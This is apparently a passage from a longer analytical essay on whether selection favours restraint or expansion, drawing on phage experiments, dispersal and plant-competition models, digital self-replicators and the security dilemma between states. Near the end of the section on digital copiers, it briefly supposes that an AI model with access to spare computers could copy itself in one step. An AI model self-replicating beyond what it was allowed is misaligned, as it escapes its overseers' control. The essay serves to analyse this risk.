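In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2006, Benjamin Kerr, Claudia Neuhauser and colleagues spread the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and a phage called T4 over a large network of small, separate populations and varied the pattern of migration between them. Prudent phages came to dominate when migrants could travel only short distances, while rapacious phages evolved when migrants could travel anywhere. The rapacious phages displaced the prudent ones when the two shared hosts, but the prudent phages were more productive when they had the hosts to themselves.

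An example with invented numbers shows how migration can decide whether prudent or rapacious phages leave more descendants. Suppose that two phages found each new population. If both are prudent, they leave 50 descendants each, and if both are rapacious, they leave 30 each. In a mixed pair, the rapacious founder leaves 55 and the prudent one 5. If the two types are equally common and migrants mix at random, half of all founders are paired with their own type. Prudent founders then leave 27.5 descendants on average and rapacious ones 42.5. If migrants come mostly from nearby, so that 90% of founders are paired with their own type, the averages are 45.5 and 32.5. Prudent founders leave more descendants than rapacious ones when that proportion exceeds about 71%.

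Populations with little migration might grow slowly because they carry harmful mutations rather than because selection has favored restraint. Cooper, Neuhauser and colleagues found in *Tipping the mutation-selection balance* that limited migration makes such mutations more common. An experiment therefore needs a control that can distinguish between these explanations.

In *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, Nahum, Harding and Kerr used three strains of *E. coli*, one that produces toxins, one that is sensitive to them, and one that is resistant. The producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer. If resistant cells grow faster, they displace more of the producers around them. Sensitive cells then have fewer producers to kill them, so they spread and displace the resistant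 cells. A patch of resistant cells can therefore bring about its own replacement by growing fast.

The team grew the bacteria in 96-well plates. Every 12 hours they diluted each well into fresh medium and moved some cells, either between neighbouring wells or between any two wells. In the control, the resistant strain lived alone and cells moved only between neighbours. At the end, the team took eight samples of the resistant strain from each of five repeats of each treatment and tested how well they competed against their common ancestor. Samples from the treatment with all three strains and local migration competed worst, as one would expect if slower growth had evolved there. Resistant cells that had lived alone with equally local migration competed significantly better, so limited migration alone cannot explain the difference.

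Restraint can even help a lineage spread. Krone, Roychoudhury and colleagues (2014), in *Fitness benefits of low infectivity in a spatially structured population of bacteriophages*, studied phages that had evolved for 550 generations on agar, a gel that keeps neighbours together. Phages that infected bacteria less readily had an advantage, and they cleared larger patches of bacteria than their ancestors had. A change to a single amino acid in the virus's coat was enough to produce this effect. The review *Social Bacteriophages* explains that slower attachment gave the bacteria more time to multiply before infection, leaving more to infect later.

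Other evidence is less favourable to restraint. In *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations*, Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) started with phages that killed their host bacteria in about 29 minutes and others that took about 37. The fast killers competed better when both kinds infected the same bacterium, but they passed on fewer infections. The team bred the phages for about 20 generations in 24 networks of 12 wells. Where bacteria were scarcest, fast killing prevailed, even if each well had started with one kind of phage. Killing was significantly slower only where bacteria were less scarce and each well had started with one kind.

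Scarcity therefore favoured rapid use of each host, as the argument for expansion would predict. But Leggett and colleagues interpret the fast killers as prudent users of the host population, because they transmit less even though they destroy each host sooner. The experiment also started with existing variants and lasted only three transfers, so a phage that combined low transmission with slow killing had little chance to appear. In Kerr's experiment, prudent phages infected fewer hosts but did not use each one more slowly. "Restraint" covers several traits, and selection can favour one of them without the others.

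Some phages restrain themselves only when they are crowded. After infecting a cell, they can either burst it or wait inside it by inserting their genes into its DNA, which the cell copies whenever it divides. *Social Bacteriophages* describes a group of phages that release a small signalling molecule as they infect bacteria. They tend to burst their hosts when the molecule is rare and to wait when it has built up, so they spread aggressively while hosts are plentiful and largely stop when hosts run short.

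### Why offspring leave a full habitat

Space differs from nutrients and prey because a newcomer can obtain it only when an occupant has gone. Hanson's colonists were travelling to empty oases, but in 1977 the biologists William Hamilton and Robert May asked whether organisms should send offspring away even if every place is already full, the habitat never changes and most travellers die.

Kisdi (2016) restates the simplest version of their model. The habitat consists of many small sites, each supporting just one adult. Every adult produces many offspring, sends some of them away, and then dies. A fraction *p* of the offspring sent away survive and land at random on other sites. At each site, one of the offspring present, chosen at random, becomes the next adult.

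If all other parents keep their offspring at home, a parent that sends some away has an advantage. Suppose each parent has 100 offspring, and only 10% of those sent away survive the journey. The parent sends 50 away, and one of the 50 that stay is certain to win the home site because no outsiders arrive to compete for it. Five travellers survive, and each has a 1 in 101 chance of winning the site where it lands. The parent therefore leaves about 1.05 successors on average, while its neighbours leave slightly less than one.

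As this habit spreads, strangers start to arrive at every site, so keeping offspring at home becomes more useful. Suppose that nearly all parents send away a share *v* of their offspring, while a rare parent sends a share *u*. The rare parent's expected number of successors has two parts:

at home: (1 − *u*) ÷ (1 − *u* + *pv*)

elsewhere: *pu* ÷ (1 − *v* + *pv*)

In each case, the parent's own offspring at a site are divided by all the offspring competing there. A stable share is one at which the rare parent cannot do better by choosing a *u* that differs from *v*. Starting from *u* = *v*, a slight increase in *u* lowers the first part at a rate of *pv* ÷ (1 − *v* + *pv*)² and raises the second at a rate of *p* ÷ (1 − *v* + *pv*). The loss and the gain are equal when *v* = 1 − *v* + *pv*, which gives

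*v* = 1 ÷ (2 − *p*)

| Travellers that survive | Stable share sent away |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 52.6% |
| 1% | 50.3% |

The share of offspring that leave is above one half however dangerous the journey is. Offspring that stay home compete mostly with their siblings for a site the family can win only once, while those that leave compete with strangers. *The evolution of dispersal in spatially varying environments* (2001) lists reduced competition for the relatives that stay behind among the main explanations for costly dispersal.

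This strongly supports the argument for expansion. When 10% of the offspring sent away survive and other lineages send away the stable share, a lineage that sends none away keeps each of its sites with 95% probability per generation. But it wins no sites elsewhere, so it shrinks by 5% per generation and loses half its sites in about 14. The lineages that replace it do not have to plan, and there is no empty land for them to move into.

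But the population as a whole gains nothing. About 47 of every 100 offspring die while travelling, and each parent still leaves one successor on average, as it would if all offspring stayed at home. Strategies like this one can waste a great deal and still be evolutionarily stable, meaning no rare alternative can displace them once nearly everyone follows them.

The result depends on how many relatives share a site. Kisdi studied habitats in which only some individuals live in small patches. In a large patch, most competitors are strangers, so leaving does little for a traveller's relatives. Kisdi found that in such habitats a type that never travels can coexist permanently with one that sends away at least half of its offspring, but no more than Hamilton and May's share. Differences in quality between sites also tend to favour staying, since a good site usually has more offspring to send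 out, and most of them will land somewhere worse.

### The height of a forest

Trees compete for light, and a taller tree catches it before its neighbours do. If every tree in a forest were one metre tall instead of thirty, their leaves would catch the same sunlight, and the trees could use the resources that now go into their trunks to make seeds. In *Plant height and evolutionary games*, Falster and Westoby (2003) describe the vertical structure of the world's vegetation as inefficient for plant growth and attribute it to arms races. An evolutionary history of such competition may be why even Flint's single tree, which has no neighbours, grows tall.

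Suppose a tree receives 50 units of light if it is as tall as its neighbours. It gains 4 units, at their expense, for each metre it is taller than them, and loses 4 for each metre it is shorter. Building and maintaining a trunk *h* metres tall uses 0.1 × *h*² units, and the rest goes into seeds. In a forest of five-metre trees, each has 47.5 units left for seeds. A ten-metre tree among them would have 60, so its descendants would spread. Once all the trees are ten metres tall, each has only 40 units left, but a still taller tree would again do better than the others.

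The race stops when another metre of trunk uses as much as it gains. At 20 metres, an extra metre would bring in 4 units of light and use slightly more than 4, while a single tree that stayed a metre shorter would lose slightly more than it saved. Twenty metres is therefore evolutionarily stable, even though each tree has only 10 units left for seeds, a fifth of what it would have if none of them had a trunk.

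In a similar example from the University of Texas at Austin's *Competitive games among plants*, taller types invade one after another until the plants have nothing left for reproduction. These calculations compare each plant with the average of its neighbours, and the details can change when a model gives each plant a specific location. In one such model, shorter plants can invade a stand that has reached the supposedly stable height. Still, the existence of forests makes it hard to doubt the general prediction that competition for light leads to tall plants.

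### Roots in shared soil

Plants might waste resources underground in the same way. Suppose that a plant alone in its own soil takes up 20 × √*r* units of nutrients with *r* units of root, and that each unit of root uses one unit of nutrients. The plant has most left over for seeds if it grows 100 units of root. If several plants share a proportionally larger volume of soil, the total uptake depends on all of their roots, and each plant gets a share in proportion to its own. A new root then takes some nutrients from neighbours, so each plant gains by growing more. The stable outcome for each plant depends on how many are sharing:

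| Plants sharing the soil | Roots per plant | Nutrients per plant | Left for seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 225 | 300 | 75 |
| 10 | 361 | 380 | 19 |

If two plants each grew only 100 units of root, each could have 100 units left for seeds. But if one grew 100 and the other 225, the restrained plant would have about 57 left and its neighbour 128.

In *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition* (2001), Gersani, Brown and colleagues made this kind of prediction and tested it on soybeans in a greenhouse. Some plants had their own soil, and others grew in pairs that shared twice as much, so the space and nutrients per plant were the same. The plants that shared soil grew more roots and yielded less, as predicted. Several later experiments with the same design had similar results.

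However, Semchenko, Hutchings and John pointed out a flaw in this design in *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition*. A plant that shares a double-sized pot has a neighbour, but it also has twice as much soil to grow into. A small volume of soil can itself restrict growth, possibly because chemicals from a plant's roots build up and inhibit those same roots. The paired soybeans might therefore have grown more roots because they had bigger pots rather than because they had neighbours.

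The loss of yield is also uncertain. In a later growth-room experiment, soybeans with root neighbours put more of their growth into roots but no less into reproduction, so more roots alone do not show a tragedy of the commons. Other experiments had found that neighbouring plants keep their roots apart, which seemed to contradict the idea that competition makes plants grow more roots.

Cabal, Martínez-García and colleagues (2020), in *The exploitative segregation of plant roots*, offered an explanation for both findings. Their model predicts how many roots a plant will grow in total and how densely it will grow them at each point in the soil. A root far from the stem needs more tissue to connect it to the plant. A plant can benefit from growing extra roots near its own stem to take nutrients before a neighbour does. It does better to grow fewer near the neighbour's stem, where the neighbour's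 roots are dense and its own would need more connecting tissue.

They tested the prediction on pepper plants in a greenhouse. Some plants grew alone and others about four inches (10 cm) from a second plant, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Pepper Plants Pick the Perfect Path for Putting Down Roots*. The team dyed the roots to tell the plants' roots apart. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Underground dispute* shows that when two plants were close together, their roots branched mostly near their own stems. As the model predicted, the plants grew more roots in their own area than they would have alone, but did not reach as far toward each other. When plants are farther apart, the effect on total root growth reverses, and a plant invests less in roots than it would without a competitor, according to a 2020 release from CSIC, the Spanish research council.

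These results make it harder to use roots as evidence for expansion. A pepper plant with a close neighbour puts more into competing but ends up with less territory. Someone who measured only the mass of its roots might conclude that competition had made it expand, whereas a map of the roots would suggest the opposite.

This kind of waste matters to farmers because they harvest whole fields. O'Brien (2009) notes in *Tragedy of the Commons in the Field* that crop researchers have given the problem little attention. *Effects of intra-variety root competition and soil fertility on resource allocation*, a study of an old and a modern variety of wheat, describes Darwinian agriculture, an approach that tries to improve harvests by focusing on the trade-off between the success of individual plants and the performance of the whole crop. A breeder who saves seed from the biggest plants in a mixed field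 may be selecting those that took the most from their neighbours. Growing each variety in its own plot and saving seed from the most productive plot selects against such waste, for the same reason that local migration favoured prudent phages.

### Conditions that decide which way competition goes

Much depends on whether competitors share a resource or divide it. If a wall separated the roots of two plants, each plant would do best with 100 units of root, as in the first row of the table. Partial division also helps. In the University of Texas at Austin example, the race for height ends in a viable community if each plant keeps part of the resources in its own territory. In the calculation for trees, if an extra metre brought in only 2 units of light instead of 4, the stable height would be 10 metres instead of 20, and each tree would have 40 units left for seeds instead of 10.

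Sharing a resource is more likely to lead to an arms race when one competitor can take it before others reach it. In a well-stirred lake, every cell is surrounded by the same concentration of nutrients, so cells that can live on less have the advantage. In a forest, light reaches the tallest trees first. Low-growing plants that needed little light might survive in the shade, but they could not kill the tall trees by using up their light.

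Mixing over long distances usually favours heavy use of resources, while local mixing usually favours restraint. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of work on parasites, finds that theorists broadly agree on this. Highly virulent parasites soon run out of healthy hosts nearby, and they die out with their infected hosts if they cannot travel far. In one exception, *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency* (Sato et al., 2024) finds that more virulent parasites evolve in linked populations with different local conditions than in a uniform population.

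Local mixing can also lead a lineage to spread. Phages with limited migration share their hosts mostly with relatives, so those that use up the hosts harm their own lineage. Offspring in Hamilton and May's model also share their home site mostly with relatives, which is why so many of them leave. In both cases selection reduces competition within the lineage, by favoring restraint in the phages and dispersal in the offspring. Predicting whether a lineage will expand therefore requires knowing both whether relatives live close together and whether they can relieve the crowding by leaving.

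Organisms grow or spread less when doing so uses more resources or kills more offspring, but the size of the reduction varies widely. If trunks used twice as much of a tree's resources, the stable height in the example would fall by half, to 10 metres. In Hamilton and May's model, raising the death rate of offspring that leave home from 50% to 99% reduces the stable share that leave only from two thirds to about one half. The effects differ because a tree can save resources by growing a little less, while a parent that keeps more offspring at home mostly adds to the competition among them.

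Restraint is of little use to a system whose neighbours will take whatever it leaves, so it matters how easily the system can exclude rivals. Some phages can block other viruses from entering a cell they have already infected, for instance by removing the surface structure that newcomers would attach to. Such a phage could use the cell slowly without losing it to a faster competitor. *Social Bacteriophages* notes that in most cases biologists do not know why this ability evolved, and that it may sometimes be a by-product of the changes an infected cell undergoes. If exclusion is easy and reliable, a lineage can hold on to a resource without taking more of it, but if exclusion is difficult, leaving some of the resource for later mostly feeds competitors.

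## Whether selection can act on systems that last but do not copy themselves

Some systems keep what they have for a long time without ever copying themselves. The heating system that ran for twenty winters coped with open windows but left no successors. In the argument for expansion, selection works through successors that resemble the systems they came from. Robustness therefore matters to the argument only if lasting is enough for selection, or if systems that last tend to start copying themselves.

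### What survival can sort

Suppose 1,000 systems exist and none can copy themselves. Half are a fragile type that loses 10% of its remaining members each year, and half are a sturdy type that loses 1%.

| Years | Fragile systems left | Sturdy systems left | Sturdy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 10 | 174 | 452 | 72% |
| 50 | 3 | 303 | 99% |
| 200 | 0 | 67 | 100% |
| 500 | 0 | 3 | 100% |

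The equation for shares still holds, with growth factors of 0.90 and 0.99. But both factors are below one, so the number of sturdy systems falls even as their share rises. The average yearly risk of loss drops from 5.5% to about 1.1% in 50 years, although nothing new has appeared and no individual system has become sturdier.

Beaches form in much the same way. Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, quotes the biologist Leigh Van Valen on the weathering of granite. The feldspar and mica in the rock turn to clay, while the quartz grains hardly change and wash down to the shore, where they make up most beaches. Van Valen called this natural selection in the nonliving world, although the quartz grains gain nothing from it.

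Sorting by survival favours robustness, and it favours expansion only if larger holdings help a system last. They can, as in Dutta and Radner's model, where firms that built up reserves could outlast those that paid out everything above a fixed level. Bankruptcy in that model removed the other firms but did not lead any manager to start saving.

### Persistence as a kind of selection

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard thinks that differences in how long things last are enough for selection. Papale (2020) explains in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* that, for Bouchard, selection can act on anything whose parts survive or die together, and reproduction is only one way for such a thing to persist. Bouchard's main example is the quaking aspen. What looks like a forest of aspens can be a single plant whose roots have been sending up new stems for thousands of years.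 It crowds out other species as it grows, without producing separate offspring.

The biologist W. Ford Doolittle used a similar idea to defend the Gaia hypothesis that life and its environment together keep the Earth habitable. Critics had objected that natural selection cannot have shaped the Earth, because there is only one and it does not reproduce. Doolittle answered that selection can act through survival alone, in a shrinking set of individuals that neither reproduce nor compete. If life arose on many planets, those where it happened to stabilise conditions would make up a larger share of the planets that still had life billions of years later. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, distinguish this from sequential selection, in which a single system repeatedly collapses and reorganises until it reaches an arrangement that lasts.

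Samir Okasha finds selection uninteresting when it acts on things that do not reproduce, because it cannot lead to adaptations. Godfrey-Smith regards applying selection to such things as an artificial extension of Darwin's theory. Bourrat replies that a general account of selection should cover the simplest cases, even if nobody had them in mind when the theory was developed. This is a reasonable answer to Godfrey-Smith, but it does not answer Okasha's objection.

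Papale makes the same objection to Bouchard. Differences in persistence can explain why some traits become more common, but they do not easily explain where complicated new traits come from, because the population will probably die out before any member has accumulated several improvements. Suppose that a new ability requires three improvements and that each turns up independently in one system in a thousand. Among 1,000 systems that cannot copy themselves, the expected number with all three is one millionth. If the first system with one improvement can fill the population with its copies, however, any of 1,000 systems could gain the second improvement, and once that has spread too, any of 1,000 could gain the third.

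Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, agrees that sorting a fixed set only filters it, but denies that accumulation needs a population. If a lock has 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters, someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit a particular phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, even the slowest version of the search takes about ten minutes, although there is only one lock and nobody copies it.

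Arthur concludes that a single system can accumulate adaptations if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and it varies slowly enough to keep its earlier gains. Arthur offers Pando, an aspen grove of about 40 hectares, as an example. New stems come up within 30 or 40 metres of old ones, and stems on poor soil die sooner, so the grove gradually fills the better ground. If new stems could come up anywhere, these gains would not accumulate.

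Pando's stems multiply even if the grove does not, so it is not a clean case of selection without copying. The lock is a cleaner case, but it cannot break. Arthur acknowledges that the conditions assume the system never goes extinct, and the argument depends heavily on this assumption. If each spin had a 1% chance of destroying the lock, it would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of lasting through the roughly 600 spins of the slow search. A population that copies itself can lose 1% of its members in every round and replace them.

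Even where selection for persistence works, it need not favour growth. Arthur discusses Daisyworld, a model planet whose only life is daisies. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm the planet. Without white daisies to cool it, the black ones spread until the heat stops them, and the temperature settles above the level at which they grow best. The state that lasts therefore has neither the most daisies nor the fastest reproduction.

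### From survivors to copiers

Bourrat accepts that a population of mere survivors will die out. He argues that copying could nevertheless arise in such a population and then improve by selection. He makes the case with six computer simulations, mostly starting with 5,000 systems and changing one or two assumptions at a time:

1. No system can produce others. Each has a fixed chance of surviving a period, drawn at random between 0 and 99%. The population soon dies out.
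2. One system can produce others, but its offspring cannot. It dies within 300 periods, and the whole population is gone after about 700.
3. The producer passes on its ability to at most 20% of its offspring. Numbers collapse at first, then climb back to the limit of 5,000 by about period 100, when roughly a tenth of the systems can produce others. The sturdiest systems level off at about 5% of the population, because offspring do not inherit their parents' chance of survival.
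4. Offspring inherit that chance exactly. The sturdiest type quickly takes over.
5. Small mutations raise or lower the share of offspring that inherit the ability to produce others, and how reliably they inherit it. After about 104,000 periods, more than 99.5% of the population can reproduce.
6. All systems can reproduce from the start, and mutations change how closely offspring match their parents' chance of survival. After about 133,000 periods the match is as close as the model allows, and survival then rises rapidly to its maximum.

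In the fifth simulation, mutations that weaken inheritance are as common as those that strengthen it. But a system whose offspring cannot reproduce soon has no descendants left, so the weakening mutations disappear with their carriers. Selection usually requires heredity, and here it also produces heredity. In a related argument, Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave's *Selection without replicators* traces the origin of genes to long-lived molecules that interacted with many others before any replicators existed.

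Bourrat's simulations leave out the hardest step, the change from lasting to copying. He adds the first producer by hand, as a mutant, and in the second and third simulations he gives it the best survival and fertility the model allows. The simulations show that copying can spread and improve once it exists, but not that lasting leads to it.

Lasting longer might still help by giving a system more time to turn into a copier by chance. In the example with 1,000 systems, the fragile ones last 10 years on average and the sturdy ones 100, so their lifetimes add up to 55,000 years. If each system has a one-in-a-million chance per year of turning into a copier, there is about a 5% chance that at least one will do so before they all disappear. If one does, the odds are ten to one that it is a sturdy system.

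A system that copies itself no longer has to be sturdy. Suppose a type of copier loses 10% of its members each year, but every five that remain make one new copy between them. The lineage then grows by 8% a year. If it survives the risky early years, it can go from one member to outnumbering 500 sturdy non-copiers in about 72 years, even though each non-copier lasts ten times as long as a copier on average.

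### Whether growth can stand in for copying

A firm can grow a hundredfold without founding another firm, and an empire can absorb its neighbours without dividing. The equation for shares applies to both. A firm that starts with 1% of an industry would own half of it after 471 years if it grew 3% a year and the rest of the industry grew 2%, the rates in the earlier example.

But a single system can lose all its holdings at once. Suppose every firm has a 1% chance of sudden ruin each year. The chance that a given firm still exists after 471 years is less than 1%. If independent copies held the same assets, each year the lineage would lose about 1% of them but still grow by 1.97%. The average outcome is the same in both cases, but the single firm is usually ruined long before it could become dominant.

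Growth can also differ from copying in whether it supplies new variants for selection to act on, depending on how a system grows. Biologists have met this problem in plants such as strawberries, which send out runners that take root as new plants. Some botanists count all of these plants as parts of one individual. One of them, Daniel Janzen, described a whole clone of dandelions as a very large tree that puts no resources into a trunk. Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, rejects the idea that a new individual must differ genetically from its parent, since most dividing bacteria would then not be reproducing. He considers it enough that a strawberry's new plants vary, differ in how many further plants they produce, and pass on their distinctive traits.

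The same test applies to firms and empires. A restaurant chain might pass if experienced staff from one branch open the next and bring their habits with them, so that the habits of the branches that start the most new branches become common in the chain. A steelworks that adds furnaces to one site would not pass, even if it grew faster than the chain. An empire that conquers existing cities gains territory, but the new provinces do not resemble the old ones unless the conquerors remake them.

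Papale proposes a looser standard that does not require parents. Selection can change a population if its members differ in ways that affect their success and the population has a "memory", so that the results of past selection carry over. For adaptations to build up, the population must also regenerate, with new members replacing those it loses. Suppose bakeries with cash reserves last longer. People who open new bakeries will mostly see established ones with reserves, and may keep reserves too without copying any one bakery. Large bakeries would become more common in this way only if size also helped them last, or if newcomers imitated size for some other reason.

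### Copiers that arise from random code

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with random programs to find out where a first copier might come from. They mainly used BFF, a minimal programming language with ten instructions, two of which copy a single byte from one place to another. A typical run had 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In every round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could rewrite any part of itself, and split it in two again. No fitness function scored the programs or rewarded them for any result. The number of programs stayed fixed, so code could spread only by overwriting other code.

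The team detected takeovers by compressing the whole population, since a memory full of copies compresses much better than random bytes. Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs. A takeover is fast when any program can meet any other, because each copy can make more copies, and 17 doublings turn one program into 131,072. When programs on a grid could interact only with their neighbours, copiers spread outward more slowly, and different kinds coexisted and competed for space.

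The controls tested whether the copiers were just lucky accidents of the random start or of background mutation.

| Type of run | Share of runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Random start, 16,000 epochs | 40% |
| The same, without mutation and with a fixed pattern of pairings | about 50% |
| Random start, 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random start plus one hand-written copier, 128 epochs | 22% |

The third row suggests that copiers present at the start explain few of the takeovers. The fourth row shows how vulnerable a lone copier is. About half the time, it lands in the second half of a pair, where the code in the first half can destroy it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another.

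Two years later, members of the same Google team revised that explanation in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). They built a detector to recognise a copier before it spread. It ran each program with random partners for five generations and measured how much of the program survived. When programs interacted, the first copier appeared after about 5 million tested programs on average. When the team drew programs completely at random, it took 29 million. But when they drew programs in which about half the bytes were instructions, it took only 450,000, and a further adjustment reduced this to 94,000.

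Interaction is therefore not a particularly good way to find copiers. But this comparison depends on a mix of bytes that people chose using their knowledge of the language. Without that mix, blind sampling was about six times slower than interaction. Interaction does let copiers spread, since a program that never meets another has nothing to overwrite. When Knierim and colleagues stopped programs from combining pieces of code beyond a certain complexity, copiers still appeared but did not take over. This fits Bourrat's account, in which the first copier arises by chance and selection explains what happens afterwards.

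In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to random programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor. A program that solved its problem had up to a 100% chance of being selected for an interaction, falling to about 70% if it took many steps, while one that failed had a 30% chance. Copiers still overwrote every program that could not copy itself, including programs that solved their problems. The number of solved problems fell when the first copiers spread, because these needed all 32 bytes of a program for copying, leaving no room for arithmetic.

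More compact copiers later replaced them. These used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, and they were much more likely to keep working after random mutations. The replacement still happened, but more slowly, when the team stopped rewarding programs for solving problems. In these runs, copying came first, and competition among copiers then favoured robustness.

In both experiments, programs could run instructions without using up anything they had to gather. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) added an energy budget. Each of 16,384 programs received 24 units of energy per epoch, every instruction used one unit, and a program with more energy than its partner ran faster. One instruction let a program steal energy, but a fifth of what it stole was lost. Copiers still emerged from random code, and stealing became rare even though programs met at random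 and could not remember earlier partners. Pairs that stole from each other ran short of energy and slowed down, while programs that did not steal built up reserves and could overwrite a thief before it finished.

Jha and colleagues call the programs that do not steal cooperative, but point out that these programs also reproduce by overwriting others. Selection worked against stealing, which was wasteful, but programs still expanded by copying themselves. Thieves did not always disappear. When the team varied how much a theft took, the thieves' average share of the population ranged from about 8% to 31%.

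### How much depends on the medium

BFF makes copying unusually easy. One instruction moves a byte, the computer runs whatever code it finds, and every partner is a ready-made block of memory that is the right size and can always be overwritten. *Computational Life* also tested a version of Forth, another simple language, in which a single byte can copy itself. Nearly all of those runs had a takeover within 1,000 epochs.

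SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, gave the opposite result. The shortest copier the team could write for it was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a variant designed to make copying easier. No copier appeared in either version even after billions of executions, although one that the team added by hand often took over quickly. Much of the difference comes from how likely a random program is to be a copier. If all 25 bytes had to be right, about one random program in 10⁶⁰ would be a copier. In BFF, about one in 29 million was, which is close to the odds of getting three particular bytes right.

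Copying also has to be accurate enough to continue. In Coreworld, an earlier system that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues discuss, copiers only two instructions long often took over. When Coreworld's designers added a more complex copier that worked, its copying errors eventually drove it extinct.

For program copiers, the medium also supplies most of the machinery that builds a copy. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) contrasts them with self-copying patterns in cellular automata, which are grids of cells like the Game of Life. The automata's rules are comparatively simple, so the pattern itself has to contain that machinery. This requires much more than a short loop of copy instructions, and is closer to what a firm or a factory would need to reproduce without help.

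AI models run in a medium closer to BFF, because a computer can copy a model's files with an ordinary command. A model with access to spare computers could go from lasting to copying itself in one step. To copy itself, a firm would have to find new staff, premises and customers, and it can survive for centuries without trying to do so.

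## Whether systems that want only security would expand

Many states have lasted for centuries without founding another state, and some want no more than they already have. Scholars of international relations have debated for decades whether such states would still expand because of their neighbours.

Systems that want only security need not have conflicting aims. Two states that each want to keep their own land, for example, can both keep it. But each also wants to be sure of keeping it, whatever the other does. Suppose a state is safe only if its army is at least *k* times as large as its neighbour's. If defenders fight from behind walls, *k* might be one half, and both states are safe with equal armies. If *k* is 1.2, they cannot both be safe, since each army would have to be larger than the other. A state that faces an army of 100 needs 120, its neighbour then needs 144, and after ten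 such steps the latest army has more than 600.

### How seeking safety can lead to expansion

In a security dilemma, many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz 1950) traced the problem to any society in which groups live side by side with no higher authority over them, and *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gave the more exact definition used here. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbors, but states have fewer options like that. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut Germany off from its colonies and overseas trade.

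A state that builds ships with resources it already has is not expanding, but Jervis gives several reasons why a state with no wish for more territory might take some. It may want a buffer between itself and a strong neighbour. It may depend on supplies that an enemy could cut off in wartime, which is part of the reason Japan pushed into China and Southeast Asia before the Second World War. Or it may believe that only an attack will end a threat. In 1799, French leaders thought they had to go on the offensive to keep the Revolution's earlier gains.

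Territory taken for safety needs protection too. Once Britain held India, it had to treat Russia as a neighbour, and to keep the sea route to India open it had to keep rivals out of South Africa and later Egypt. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he learned of a new area Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

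Expansion driven only by a need for security can stop. In Jervis's account, borders that are easy to attack across tend to shift until they reach natural obstacles, and the state behind them can then be secure without attacking anyone. His example of a state that gained security easily is the United States, which had oceans on two sides. Yet the United States spent much of the time it had this security expanding across a continent, so removing the fear of attack does not remove other reasons to expand.

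### Attack, defence and trust

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it, and on whether states can tell forces meant for attack from forces meant for defence.

The table shows the first variable with invented payoffs for a state that wants only security.

| What the two states do | Payoff if defence is easier | Payoff if attack is easier |
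|---|---|---|
| Neither expands | 10 | 10 |
| Only this state expands | 6 | 9 |
| Both expand | 5 | 4 |
| Only the neighbour expands | 4 | 0 |

A state that wants only security prefers that neither side expand, whether defence or attack is easier. If defence is easier, it does better by holding back as long as it sees more than a 20% chance that its neighbour will too. If attack is easier, it has to be more than 80% sure that its neighbour will hold back, because a mistake could destroy it. A state that thinks the odds are even will therefore hold back when defence is easier and expand when attack is easier. Its neighbour makes the same calculation, so it may expand just because it suspects that the first state will.

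The second variable affects how sure a state can be that its neighbour is peaceful. Suppose that half of all neighbours are aggressive, and that 90% of peaceful states but only 10% of aggressive ones rely entirely on fixed forts. A state whose neighbour relies entirely on forts can then be 90% sure that the neighbour is peaceful. That is enough even if attack is easier than defence.

It is harder to infer a state's intentions from real weapons. Jervis points out that aggressors also build forts, to protect one border while they attack across another. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. And if attack has a large enough advantage, peaceful states will also buy offensive weapons, because defence would be too expensive. Missiles on submarines were a clearer case when he was writing. One side's missile submarines were little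 use for finding and sinking the other's, so each side could build more of them without giving the other a military reason to respond.

Leaders also have to judge correctly whether attack or defense has the advantage. In 1914, Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century had convinced leaders that attack did, so both sides felt strong pressure to strike first. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis writes that if the armies had known this beforehand, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's territory. States that want only security can therefore end up fighting because they misjudge the effects of technology.

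### How much power is enough

Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer both assume that states want to survive and that no higher authority protects them, but they disagree about how much power such states should seek.

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz argued that states care first about keeping their position, and only then about gaining more power. A state that grows too strong frightens the others into combining against it. He compared states to firms in a market, where those that respond badly to competition, for instance by overreaching, lose out. History partly supports him. Jervis notes that most major campaigns of expansion have come from a single dominant state, such as Napoleon's France or Hitler's Germany, while coalitions of rough equals have usually defended the existing order. But coalitions are unreliable, and three of those against Napoleon fell apart before his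 enemies beat him.

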